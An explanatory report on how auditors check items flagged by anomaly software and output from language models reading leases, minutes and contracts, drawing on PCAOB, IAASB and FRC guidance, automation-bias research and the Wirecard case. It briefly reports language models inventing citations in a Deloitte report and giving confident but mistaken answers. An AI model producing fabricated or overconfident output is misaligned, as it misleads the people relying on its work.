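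This works because the auditor tested the common cause against every item in the group, rather than assuming it applied to them all, and could do so without opening 900 files.

#### Sampling the flagged items

Several commenters asked the PCAOB whether auditors could test a sample of the flagged items or had to test them all. The board required neither. Auditors choose the procedures, including how to select items, as long as the resulting evidence, together with other relevant evidence, is enough for the purpose of the test. They can therefore sample the flagged items, but have to be ready to defend that decision to an inspector.

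The IAASB's 2023 guidance is more useful, although it isn't binding and doesn't apply to the audit of Harwick's American parent. Under it, an auditor may test a sample of the flagged items when there is a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about all of them. If the items differ too much, the auditor can divide them into groups of similar items, for example by value, or by date if many occurred on the same day. If that isn't possible, the auditor can test every flagged item or apply a different procedure to the whole population.

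The condition about similarity matters. If Harwick's auditor drew 60 entries at random from the mixed list of 10,178, there would be about a 34% chance that none was wrong. The auditor might then conclude that the tool had raised a false alarm. But 60 clean entries support only the conclusion that the error rate is below 5%, which on this list could mean about 500 wrong entries.

A sample of flagged items is more persuasive when they all have the same cause. Suppose the tool flagged 3,000 payroll entries because a new program posts them at midnight. If software confirms that the program created all 3,000 and that nobody changed them afterwards, a person who checks 60 learns a lot about the rest. Without that confirmation, the 3,000 could include a manual entry that the sample misses.

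The PCAOB could have adopted the IAASB's condition without prescribing any particular procedure. Because it did not, two American firms with identical lists could reasonably disagree about how much work the standard requires.

### How auditors shorten the list without investigating it

Through its oversight work, the PCAOB had already found auditors breaking its standards when they evaluated items their software had identified. A team with 339 hours of work ahead and a reporting deadline has several tempting ways to finish sooner, and some leave much clearer traces in the working papers than others.

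#### Tightening the threshold

An auditor who thinks the list is too long can raise the score at which the tool flags an entry. The first row of this table repeats the original example, and the other two show what could happen at higher cut-offs. Their catch rates of 60% and 30% are invented, but any tool that ranks entries imperfectly has a similar trade-off between a shorter list and a higher catch rate.

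| Cut-off | Entries flagged | Wrong entries on the list | Share of the list that is wrong | Wrong entries missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,178 | 180 | 1.8% | 20 | 339 hours |
| Higher | 1,120 | 120 | 11% | 80 | 37 hours |
| Highest | 160 | 60 | 38% | 140 | 5 hours |

The shortest list of flagged entries leaves 140 errors unflagged, compared with 20 for a longer list. It still looks like the best list because more than a third of its entries contain errors and the reviewer can check them all in a morning.

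Changing the settings is sometimes justified. According to the IAASB, an unexpected result may mean the auditor misunderstood the business or designed the test badly. The auditor can discuss the data with managers, examine its quality again and refine the test. For instance, if Harwick changed its accounting system in June and some months of data are unreliable, the auditor may test those months by another method.

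The same guidance lists three bad reasons for changing the settings: to reduce work, to produce the same number of flagged items as last year, and to hide the effect of data the auditor knows to be poor. Under the guidance, an auditor who lacks the time to investigate should change the audit plan to make time. This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow if the partner agreed the fee and the deadline months earlier.

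Two commenters asked the PCAOB how its rules apply when an auditor modifies the analysis after the first run. The new paragraphs contain no specific rule for this. Under the general documentation standard, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. If the team keeps only the last run, the file shows that the tool flagged 160 entries and a person investigated all of them, and an inspector would have no reason to suspect that an earlier run had flagged 10,178.

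A team can prevent this by saving every run, with its settings, the number of flagged items and the reason for any change. It can also test some of the entries that a change removed, to see whether the new setting is safe. In the table, moving from the original cut-off to the highest one removes 10,018 entries, 120 of which are wrong. Checking about 250 of the removed entries at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error and would take only about eight hours.

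The IAASB's August 2026 draft of ISA 520, on analytical procedures, would limit how far a figure can differ from the auditor's expectation without being investigated. According to the AUASB's summary, the auditor would have to develop an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement, then decide how large a difference to accept without investigation. That amount couldn't exceed performance materiality, which auditors set below overall materiality when planning their tests to allow for undetected errors. The auditor would have to investigate any larger difference to determine whether there is a misstatement.

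The limit is less strict than it sounds when the auditor divides an account into parts. Suppose Harwick's performance materiality is $1.5 million and the auditor compares sales with an expected figure for each month. Sales could be $1.4 million too high every month, or $16.8 million over the year, without triggering an investigation. Commenting on an earlier draft in March, AUASB staff suggested guidance that the threshold needs to be lower when the auditor works with smaller parts of a population. They also suggested that auditors shouldn't raise the threshold after finding differences. The IAASB should adopt both suggestions. The second would be just as useful for the cut-off on an anomaly score, which a limit in dollars doesn't cover.

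#### Accepting an explanation

Suppose 400 of the flagged entries date from the same week in December and were all posted after 10 p.m. Harwick's finance director says the accounting system had failed and staff were catching up. This explanation is plausible, and the auditor could clear all 400 entries after one conversation.

The PCAOB's 2023 proposal included a note that auditors should obtain evidence to evaluate managers' answers about flagged items. The board left the note out of the final text because its standards already provide that inquiry alone isn't sufficient evidence for a conclusion. The duty is therefore unchanged, although paragraph .49 doesn't state it.

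To test the explanation, Harwick's auditor could ask the IT department for its record of the failure. The auditor should also look for facts that would contradict it. If the system failed for everyone, other departments should have late entries that week too, and the late entries should match paperwork from the days when the system was down. The draft of ISA 330 would explicitly require that the auditor's procedures not be biased towards evidence that confirms what managers say or exclude evidence that contradicts it.

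This shortcut is relatively easy to see in the file, because the reviewer finds a note of a discussion with the finance director and no record from anybody else. An email in which the director repeats the explanation adds no independent evidence.

#### Clearing items in bulk

An auditor can also misuse grouping. In the exchange-rate example, the auditor might check five of the 900 payments, find that exchange rates explain all five, and clear the other 895 for the same reason. The auditor would then miss the 30 payments that have some other cause.

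Identical comments beside hundreds of items don't prove that the auditor cleared them in bulk, because a properly tested group would have identical comments too. The file for a properly tested group would also contain the recalculation for each payment and identify the 30 that failed. If the auditor cleared the group in bulk, an inspector would find five tested payments and no basis for extending the result to the rest. If the firm keeps the software's log, the inspector may also see that one person cleared 895 items in the same minute.

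Bulk clearance can be harder to detect when the reviewer works through the items individually but stops paying attention, because the log shows two minutes on each entry, just as it would for a careful review.

The standards provide one later chance to catch these shortcuts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the auditor must evaluate, in the overall review near the end of the audit, whether the team gathered sufficient evidence about unusual or unexpected transactions identified earlier. If it didn't, the auditor must change the procedures or perform more. This review can catch a weak explanation or an untested group if the reviewer looks beyond the conclusion. It won't catch entries that dropped off the list when someone changed the cut-off, unless the file shows they were once on it.

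### The entries that nobody examined

At the original cut-off, 989,822 of Harwick's entries remain unflagged, and 20 of them are wrong. Under paragraph .50 of AS 2301, an auditor who selects specific items for testing should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a misstatement that would be material, alone or together with others. If there is, the auditor has to perform further substantive procedures to address that risk.

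If the auditor used the tool to select 10,178 entries for a person to test, the other 989,822 are remaining items and paragraph .50 applies to them. If the auditor used the tool to test every entry, there are no remaining items in that sense, and the general duty to obtain enough evidence applies instead.

Whether an item counts as tested should depend on what the tool checked, not on how the auditor describes the procedure. Software that matches an invoice with a dispatch record has at least compared their dates and quantities. A low anomaly score shows only that an entry resembles other entries, so the auditor should treat that entry as untested.

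#### When a whole-population test flags nothing

Some commenters asked the PCAOB whether the auditor needs to do more if a test of the whole population flags nothing. The board replied that circumstances vary too much for it to specify when such a test is enough. In its example, an auditor who uses the company's own data to match quantities invoiced with quantities shipped may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

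This refusal is easier to defend than the one on sampling. The sales to Harwick's invented customer would pass that match without a flag, so auditors following a rule that a clean match is enough would have accepted the fraud. Requiring them to do more every time would waste work when the data came straight from an independent source.

The IAASB similarly says that the tool's result does not require auditors to investigate unflagged items further, but they must still obtain sufficient evidence about the whole population, flagged and unflagged. That evidence can come from tests elsewhere in the audit or from separate procedures. The IAASB also cautions that its guidance assumes certain kinds of tools and may not suit more advanced ones. This caution matters for anomaly models, which may give no reason for leaving an entry unflagged.

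#### What a second look can find

An auditor who examines a few unflagged entries at random is unlikely to find an error when errors are rare. With 20 wrong entries among 989,822, a random sample of 60 has only about a 0.1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to draw about 138,000 entries, and examining them at two minutes each would take 4,600 hours.

The sample of 60 can still detect a serious breakdown. If the tool had read the wrong column of the file and left 10% of the unflagged entries wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of those errors. A clean result therefore suggests that the tool hasn't failed badly, but provides almost no evidence about the last 20 errors.

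To find false entries that the tool doesn't flag, the auditor has to use tests that don't depend on an entry looking unusual. A false entry that increases Harwick's inventory may resemble thousands of genuine ones, but counting the pumps could expose it. Letters to customers and records obtained directly from the bank can expose false sales.

The auditor can also plant errors in a copy of the ledger and run the tool on it. If the tool flags 45 of 50, that supports the claimed 90% catch rate, and the five it missed may show where to look. But the test may overstate the catch rate, because errors an auditor invents are probably easier to spot than errors somebody has tried to hide.

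The size of the missed errors also matters. At $15,000 each, the 20 wrong entries would total $300,000. That is within the $500,000 margin between performance materiality of $1.5 million and overall materiality, so Harwick's accounts could contain these errors without being materially misstated if the company corrected everything else. At $30,000 each, the errors would total $600,000 and exceed the margin. This is why, under the IAASB's guidance, performance materiality still applies when a tool covers an entire population. The auditor shouldn't assume that the missed errors are of average size, because people have more reason to disguise a false entry when the amount is large.

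#### Accounts with no flags under the draft ISA 330

The draft of ISA 330 would add a stage for the auditor to step back and evaluate whether the procedures have produced enough evidence to respond to the risks. For Harwick's subsidiary, that would be a natural point to ask what the tool could have missed. The draft would still require tests of details when an auditor responds to a significant risk with substantive procedures alone.

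It would allow less direct testing of the figures for lower risks. An auditor could rely on tests of controls alone if the risk is neither significant nor near the higher end of the range, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The AUASB staff also noted in March that dropping compulsory substantive testing of every material balance would depart from PCAOB standards, which require it even when the auditor considers the risk low.

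The difference could matter a great deal when software helps assess the risk. Suppose an anomaly model flags nothing in the subsidiary's $12 million of warehouse costs, and the team decides there is no risk of material misstatement. Under the draft, the team might then do no substantive testing of those costs, so an error the model couldn't recognise would get no second check. The American parent's auditors would still do some substantive testing of a significant account, whatever the model found.

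*Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, lists extra documentation among the possible costs of the proposals, particularly where auditors do no substantive testing on a material item because they have identified no risk. The extra documentation is worthwhile, and it should explain whether the tool could have detected the kinds of error that matter in the account, because a model trained without examples of disguised warehouse costs will return the same empty list whether or not the subsidiary has one.

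## Checking what a language model says about documents

An auditor can usually resolve a flagged journal entry by comparing it with an invoice. Checking what a language model writes about a document takes more work, because the model may leave out an important clause even when everything it writes is accurate.

Suppose Harwick's audit firm also audits Calder Stores, an invented retail chain that rents 4,000 shops and warehouses. Under current accounting rules, a company records most leases of more than a year as a liability, roughly equal to today's value of the rent it has committed to pay. The firm needs the length, rent and renewal options of each Calder lease, and a model can extract them from all 4,000 leases overnight. At Harwick, the firm wants to use models to summarise the board's minutes and find sales contracts with terms that affect revenue.

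### Five faults and how to find them

Each of the FRC's five faults in language-model output needs a different check.

| Fault | Example | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The summary of Harwick's minutes reports a $5 million loan to a director that the minutes never mention | Look for the passage behind the claim |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a lawsuit that the board discussed in June | Read the minutes |
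| Distortion | The board discussed closing a factory, but the summary reports that it decided to | Compare the wording with the passage |
| Faulty reasoning | A lease runs for ten years and the tenant may renew for five, so the model records a term of fifteen | Apply the accounting rule, which counts the extra years only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew |
| Inconsistency | The model treats a discount as a refund in one sales contract but not in another with the same clause | Compare the answers for similar clauses |

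A hallucination can get through a large firm's own review. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* describes a non-audit report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The report cited studies that don't exist, misquoted a judge and included a fake reference to a court decision. An expert in welfare law noticed the errors, and Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used a language model to help produce the report.

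The accountancy body ICAEW gave three chatbots a test audit case and had each set performance materiality as a percentage of overall materiality. One chose 60%, which implies moderate risk. Claude chose 75%, the figure for low risk, partly on the grounds that there was "no explicit evidence of control deficiencies". ICAEW found that Claude had missed that a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff might point to weak controls, and had assumed that a long relationship with the auditor meant lower risk. Both percentages are ordinary, so an auditor who saw only the number would have had no reason to question it.

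A few answers like these show what can go wrong but not how often, and the FRC's guidance gives no error rates. A firm that quotes a rate should explain what it counted. Suppose the tool extracts ten terms from each of Calder's leases and gets 99% of the terms right. If the mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of the leases, or about 380, contain at least one wrong term. The tool would have to get 99.9% of the terms right to reduce that to 1% of the leases.

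### How a small error grows

An agent working on Calder's leases might convert each scan to text, extract the terms, calculate the liability and draft a note for the audit file. If the scanning software reads an annual rent increase of 3% as 8%, the calculated total rent on a 20-year lease starting at $100,000 a year rises from about $2.7 million to $4.6 million. The calculation compounds one misread digit every year, an effect the FRC calls amplification.

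Information can also change between steps even when each step does its job. A lease might let Calder renew if the landlord's lender agrees. One step shortens this to "a right to renew with consent", the next shortens it to "a right to renew", and the calculation then adds the extra years. Two components can also interpret the same value differently. If the extraction step supplies a monthly rent and the calculator treats it as annual, the liability comes out at a twelfth of the correct figure.

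In all three cases the arithmetic is right, so a reviewer who recalculates the liability finds nothing wrong. The FRC suggests cutting unnecessary steps, placing reviews between the remaining ones, and setting rules that outputs must meet, such as a plausible range. Calder's auditor could set the software to stop at any annual increase above 5% until a person has looked at the lease. Human review is most useful straight after extraction, when the reviewer can still compare a number with its clause.

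### Board minutes, which the auditor still reads

The FRC's March 2026 guidance includes two examples of an imaginary firm deciding how to use and check a tool. In the first, the firm wants a model to summarise board minutes, which auditors read to understand a company and spot risks.

The firm worries that the tool will omit, distort or invent information. Software first divides the minutes into labelled passages so the model can cite the source of each statement. The model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results, with separate instructions for each task. At Harwick, the search for themes might pick up four brief remarks about the same customer paying late, none of which seemed important at the time. Specialists write the instructions, which tell the model to include a matter when its relevance is uncertain. An auditor who wants to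 change the instructions can consult a central team.

The auditor still has to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor looks more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what they knew about the company or affects their assessment of its risks. The firm suggests giving this work to someone who understands the company.

The firm considered whether a more complex system could remove the need for a person to read the minutes. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that having a person read them was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. The tool therefore helps mainly by directing the auditor's attention, and it does not save reading time.

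Much of the rest is left to judgement. The tool can make some errors and still pass certification, though the firm would have tolerated fewer if nobody had to read the minutes. The example doesn't specify whether the auditor should read the minutes or the summary first. An auditor who starts with the summary may look only for the matters it mentions, which makes an omission harder to notice. The firm also trains its auditors not to mistake a summary of the minutes for a complete account of the company's year.

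### Sales contracts, most of which nobody reads

In the second example, the tool chooses which sales contracts the auditor will test. The model searches every contract for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly. Some signs are clear, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit. Others need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. The model extracts the relevant passages and evaluates them with a separate prompt for each sign. A calculator turns the results into a risk score for each contract, and the contracts that score above a threshold become the auditor's sample.

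The firm identifies four ways this could go wrong. Its instructions might specify the wrong content, the model might miss content it was meant to extract, the model might assess the extracted content incorrectly, or the weights and threshold might be unsuitable. Accounting specialists help set the weights and threshold. A central team tests each prompt before release, including on some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person for help.

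On the audit itself, people check the tool much less than they do with the minutes. Nobody checks the tool's score for each contract. The auditor decides any questions the tool refers to them and considers whether its overall selection fits what they know about the company. They then test the selected contracts in detail. As they do, they are supposed to watch for signs that the tool has ranked these contracts badly or that the others are riskier than expected.

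The firm works out how much assurance about revenue it still needs after allowing for its other procedures, then judges how reliably the tool must find risky contracts to provide it. It also compares the tool with other ways of selecting risky items. The FRC gives no figures for any of these judgements.

The weakness of this design is that the model's omission can keep a contract out of the sample the auditor reads. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, and one of Harwick's contracts should score 30 for a right of return and 25 for its length. If the model misses the right of return, the score falls from 55 to 25 and the contract drops out of the sample. The auditor is unlikely to discover the omission by reading other contracts.

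A random sample of the low-scoring contracts would be a better safeguard. If 1,100 of Harwick's contracts fell below the threshold, the auditor could read 59 of them. If none of the 59 had been wrongly excluded, that would support the conclusion that the tool had wrongly excluded fewer than 5% of the 1,100, or fewer than 55 contracts. The FRC's example doesn't include this step, although it allows for other procedures on the same revenue.

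### Checking 4,000 leases

Comparing some rows of the model's spreadsheet with the Calder leases they describe can reveal a misread term. It can't reveal an item missing from the spreadsheet, just as checking Harwick's recorded sales wouldn't reveal the unrecorded ones.

Suppose Calder supplies 3,960 files, and 40 of them contain two leases each because somebody scanned the leases together. The model extracts one lease from each file and returns 3,960 rows. The number of rows matches the number of files, but 40 leases are missing. The auditor therefore has to draw the sample from the files and read each sampled file to the end. A sample of 59 files has a 45% chance of including at least one with two leases, and a sample of 299 has about a 96% chance. The auditor can look for leases that Calder never supplied by starting from its payments to landlords.

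As with Harwick's invoices, finding no errors in a random sample of 59 leases supports an error rate below 5%, which could still mean nearly 200 misread leases. Finding none in a sample of 299 lowers the limit to 1%, or 40 misread leases, but checking the larger sample takes about 150 hours at half an hour per lease.

Whether 40 mistakes matter depends on which leases they affect. Suppose Calder's lease liability is $800 million and materiality is $8 million. The leases on 20 large warehouses are $12 million each, and the other leases average about $140,000. At an interest rate of 5%, reading a 20-year lease as a 10-year one reduces a $12 million liability by about $4.6 million, so two such mistakes would be material. The same proportional mistake on 40 average shop leases would total only about $2.1 million.

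A random sample of 299 leases has a 14% chance of including either of two misread warehouse leases. The auditor should therefore read all 20 large leases and sample the rest. The list of large leases should come from Calder's rent payments, because a list based on the model's figures would omit any large lease the model misread as small.

If the auditor finds one misread lease among the 299, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or more than 60 leases. Correcting that row doesn't change the limit. The auditor also needs to find out why the model misread it and search the other leases for the same wording or kind of scan.

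### When auditors trust a model too little

These checks are useful only if auditors respond sensibly to the results, and experiments have found auditors trusting computers both too much and too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a computer. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested auditors for this tendency with a case about a bank's allowance for bad loans.

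The working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes 170 senior auditors from the Big 4. All received evidence from their own firm that the bank might have overstated its profit by $28 million. Some read that the firm's human specialists had produced it, and the others that its AI system had. The bank's managers, who preferred to make no adjustment, had a different estimate based on detailed market data. Auditors with the AI evidence proposed an average adjustment of $11.2 million, compared with $19.8 million for those with the human evidence.

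When the managers' estimate relied more on their staff's judgement, the gap was much smaller ($19.9 million against $22.1 million) and could have been due to chance. The auditors seem to have discounted the AI mainly when the managers' method looked rigorous, although the managers had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices.

The result is less firm than those averages suggest. The researchers excluded 29 people who failed questions about the case. With all 199 participants included, the effect of the managers' method on aversion is no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors in 2026 may react differently.

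Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments on how auditors use AI-supported advice from specialists. In the first, some auditors began by writing about their strongest professional skills, an exercise intended to make them less defensive. The researchers write for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that they had expected auditors to doubt the algorithms or dislike their hidden reasoning, but came to see the problem as a threat to auditors' professional identity. If so, a more accurate or transparent model may not win over an auditor who feels it is replacing their expertise.

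Finance managers at audited companies seem less wary of AI than auditors are. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, managers whose companies used AI accepted a patent value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a person. Managers at companies that didn't use AI trusted it almost as much as a person.

Auditors can also miss fraud risks by rejecting a model's help. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors who used it did best. The article gives no sample size, but the result makes sense because an extra suggestion does little harm in this task and an expert can discard the bad ones.

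### When reviewers accept too much

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like checking Calder's leases. In it, 2,784 people saw tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Requiring some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged one made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and people sceptical of AI caught errors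 more reliably. The participants were members of the public, but software for auditors often has the same design, in which accepting an answer takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested people with more relevant experience. They gave 813 finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers scored each manager from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's work averaged only 0.48, although all of them reviewed such documents as part of their jobs.

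The researchers mainly wanted to know whether it matters if a company calls its AI an "employee" instead of a "tool". Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, the "employee" label led to less careful checking, lowering the score by about 0.07 from a base of 0.44, a fall of 16%. These managers also took less personal responsibility for the documents, and their requests for a second review rose by 22 percentage points, from 50%.

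That finding rests on a small group. About 23% of the managers in the original survey worked at such companies, which would be roughly 190 of the 813, split between three versions of the experiment. Researchers at the consultancy BCG helped run the experiment. BCG's summary of the article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, but omits that the effect was limited to managers at such companies.

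AI help can improve one part of a job and weaken another. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people who audit AI systems rather than company accounts. With help from AI agents, they found more ways to make a system misbehave and explored a wider range of problems. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. The drafts came at the end of the process, when a reviewer of audit papers would also be short of time.

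Pressures unrelated to the model's accuracy also affect how people check its output. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study of 84 external auditors, in which those who thought their tool was sophisticated were more likely to lean towards the answer they believed their supervisors wanted. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

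Auditors may also be less careful with a test that somebody else designed. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026) found that auditors who inherit a data test feel less ownership of it and are less skeptical as a result. A short memo on how the test was developed reduced this effect. This matters for the FRC's examples, where specialists write the prompts and the auditor must use them. Centrally written prompts are probably still better than prompts that nobody has tested, but the firm should explain to the audit team how it developed the prompts and where they failed.

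Aversion to AI and over-reliance on it may both come from reviewers taking the easier option. The auditors in the bank case could avoid a dispute with the client by discounting the AI, and the people checking emissions figures could avoid extra typing by accepting it. If that is right, a firm can learn more from what happens after a reviewer disagrees with a model than from asking whether its staff trust AI. Reviewers would disagree less often if they then had to fill in a form, delay the audit or argue with the client.

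### Ways of arranging the check

Many firms start by warning their staff. The FRC relies partly on training about faulty output in both of its examples. Scientific American describes an experiment in which a warning made people significantly more likely to verify an AI's summaries of sources, but had no significant effect on how often they checked its answers to maths problems. Some participants already trusted AI with maths, and some blamed the time limit. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms also try to control automation bias by restricting how staff use AI tools and training junior auditors, but their qualitative study didn't measure whether this works.

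#### Reading the source first

The reviewer can form a view before seeing the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide first. That research didn't test auditors, but this arrangement has the best support of those discussed here. It is also the only one that gives a reviewer a good chance of noticing something the model left out.

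Recording lease terms without seeing the model's answers is too slow for all 4,000 leases, which would take 2,000 hours at half an hour each. Calder's auditor could instead do this for a sample of 299 and have software list the differences from the model's answers. Agreeing with the model would then take as much effort as disagreeing, which would remove the incentive that led people to accept wrong emissions figures.

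The timing of human involvement seems to matter in other fields too. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had 288 researchers in 103 teams check published social science results. Teams that worked alongside ChatGPT did better than teams that let it lead with minimal oversight, but no better than teams without it. An auditor who joins in only to approve an agent's conclusion is closer to the teams that let ChatGPT lead.

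#### Linking each claim to its passage

In both FRC examples, the model has to cite the passage behind its output. The FRC expects this to reduce hallucinations and make review easier, but it offers no measurements. The research cited in *Trusting the Tool* gives this approach qualified support. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

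When a model reports the rent in a lease and links to the rent clause, the auditor can check the number in seconds. A link is less helpful for a conclusion that depends on several clauses. It can also lead to a passage that no longer applies. If a lease has a ten-year term and a later amendment extends it to twenty, a link to the original clause will appear to confirm the wrong answer. Links also don't show the auditor what the model left out.

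#### Using a second model as a critic

The FRC cites no evidence of how many errors a second model catches when it reviews the first one's work. Suppose the first model misreads 40 of Calder's leases. If the second catches 90% of those misreadings, four remain. But if 30 of those leases are scans that neither model can read properly, the second model catches nine of the other ten and 31 remain.

The critic may also give the first model's answer too much weight. *Trusting the Tool* reports that language models looking for security flaws in code defer unevenly to findings supplied by another program. A firm could reduce this risk by having the second model extract the lease terms itself, without seeing the first model's answers, and sending any differences to a person.

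#### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The arrangement that takes the least human work is to have a person review only the cases the model refers to them, as in the FRC's contract example. This relies on the model flagging uncertainty when it is wrong. The FRC warns that models' answers tend to sound confident even when they are mistaken, and it gives no evidence on how reliably its hypothetical tool would refer the cases that need review.

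Suppose the model marks 200 of Calder's leases as uncertain, and these include 25 of the 40 it misread. A careful reviewer can read the 200 and correct all 25 errors in about 100 hours, finding many more errors per hour than by reading leases at random. The other 15 errors are among the 3,800 leases that the model did not mark and nobody reads. If the auditor also checked 299 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 15 would be about 71%. Finding one would give the auditor a reason to stop relying on the model's marks to decide which leases need review.

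## How human checking has failed before

Checking a model's reading of 4,000 leases is a new version of an old job. Senior auditors have always reviewed trainees' work, and auditors at every level have had to decide whether to believe what managers tell them. Regulators have investigated some of the audits in which these checks failed, and researchers have asked auditors about the shortcuts they take. Most of this evidence predates language models, but people who review AI output face many of the same deadlines and incentives.

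### What skepticism looks like in practice

Suppose Harwick's warehouse manager says the water utility's pumps left on 30 December, but the haulier's record shows 4 January. A skeptical auditor has to find out why the dates differ, but doesn't have to think the manager is lying. The PCAOB's *Maintaining and Applying Professional Skepticism in Audits* (2012), Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 10, reminds auditors of this duty, and reminds them not to settle for less than persuasive evidence just because they believe managers are honest. Where the risk is higher, skepticism should lead the auditor to better evidence, such as records from an independent source.

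Inspectors can't observe an attitude, so they infer it from what the auditor did. In one of the alert's examples, an audit team had several outside prices for hard-to-value financial instruments. It tested the company's figure against whichever price was closest and didn't evaluate how far the others differed. In another, a company had stopped making a product line and had sold none of it for nine months. The team tested the main assumptions behind the company's allowance for the unsold stock only by asking managers about them.

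The first team's mistake is more instructive because the team had independent evidence but used it in a way that was unlikely to contradict the company. A reviewer can make the same mistake with a model that reads contracts by opening only the passages it cites.

### Counting the failures

The alert doesn't include a count of how often inspectors found such problems. *Top 10 Audit Deficiencies* (Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson, 2001) counts the failures the SEC alleged in actions against auditors over fraudulent accounts between 1987 and 1997. Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud* reports on a follow-up for 1998 to 2010 by the same researchers and Terry Neal.

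| Failure alleged by the SEC | 1987–1997 (45 cases) | 1998–2010 (81 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | 80% | 73% |
| Lack of due professional care | 71% | 67% |
| Lack of professional skepticism | 60% | 60% |

In 40% of the earlier cases, the SEC alleged that auditors had relied too much on asking managers questions. Some auditors hadn't followed up explanations that contradicted evidence they already had. In 29% of the cases the problem was with letters asking customers to confirm what they owed. Some auditors had let the company post the letters itself, which gave it a chance to intercept them.

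Both studies excluded cases that had no real audit to analyse. There were 11 in the first period, including some in which a person who wasn't a certified accountant had posed as an auditor, and six in the second.

The 60% figure for lack of skepticism comes from cases the SEC took up because it was investigating a fraud, so it can't be applied to audits in general. Nobody made the same count for audits of honest companies, where an equally trusting auditor would have come to no harm. The companies in the second study were also small, with median assets and revenue below $40 million.

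The three categories also overlap. The SEC alleged all three failures in 42 of the 81 later cases, which is about six in seven of the cases where it alleged a lack of skepticism. When an auditor hasn't collected enough evidence, "lack of skepticism" may be little more than another description of the same gap. The figures are more useful for describing skepticism failures than for identifying their causes.

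Routine inspections give a broader picture because they don't depend on a fraud being discovered. CFO's *How Audit Skepticism Has Fallen Short* (2013) describes a PCAOB study of firms that audit 100 or fewer public companies. Between 2007 and 2010, about 44% of them had at least one significant deficiency. The causes were poor supervision, weak technical skills or too little skepticism, but the article doesn't give a figure for each.

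### Wirecard: a trustee's word for the bank's

The German payments company Wirecard reported large revenues from partner firms that supposedly processed card payments in Asia. It said the cash from this business was in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in such accounts was missing. EY had audited Wirecard for about ten years.

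Auditors normally test a bank balance by asking the bank to confirm it directly. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports, citing people with first-hand knowledge, that EY did not seek this confirmation between 2016 and 2018 from OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. Instead, EY relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

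The trustee was a separate party, so EY formally had outside evidence, but he was confirming the existence of money he was supposed to be holding. If he was mistaken or dishonest, asking him again couldn't reveal it.

EY apparently did ask the trustee again. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that in March 2016 a statement from the trustee nearly exposed the truth about the accounts, because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard's managers hurried to find an explanation, and the trustee then assured EY that he held the cash. EY declined to comment on the report. If the report is right, EY noticed a conflict in the evidence and resolved it by relying on the trustee, whose own statement had caused it.

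The German parliament appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach, whose team reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, Wambach found that EY had missed signs of fraud in its 2014 to 2016 Wirecard audits and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. For 2018, Wambach argued that EY's data wasn't detailed enough to check individual transactions. EY appeared to have validated the Asian revenue only indirectly, through balances that the partner firms and the trustee confirmed.

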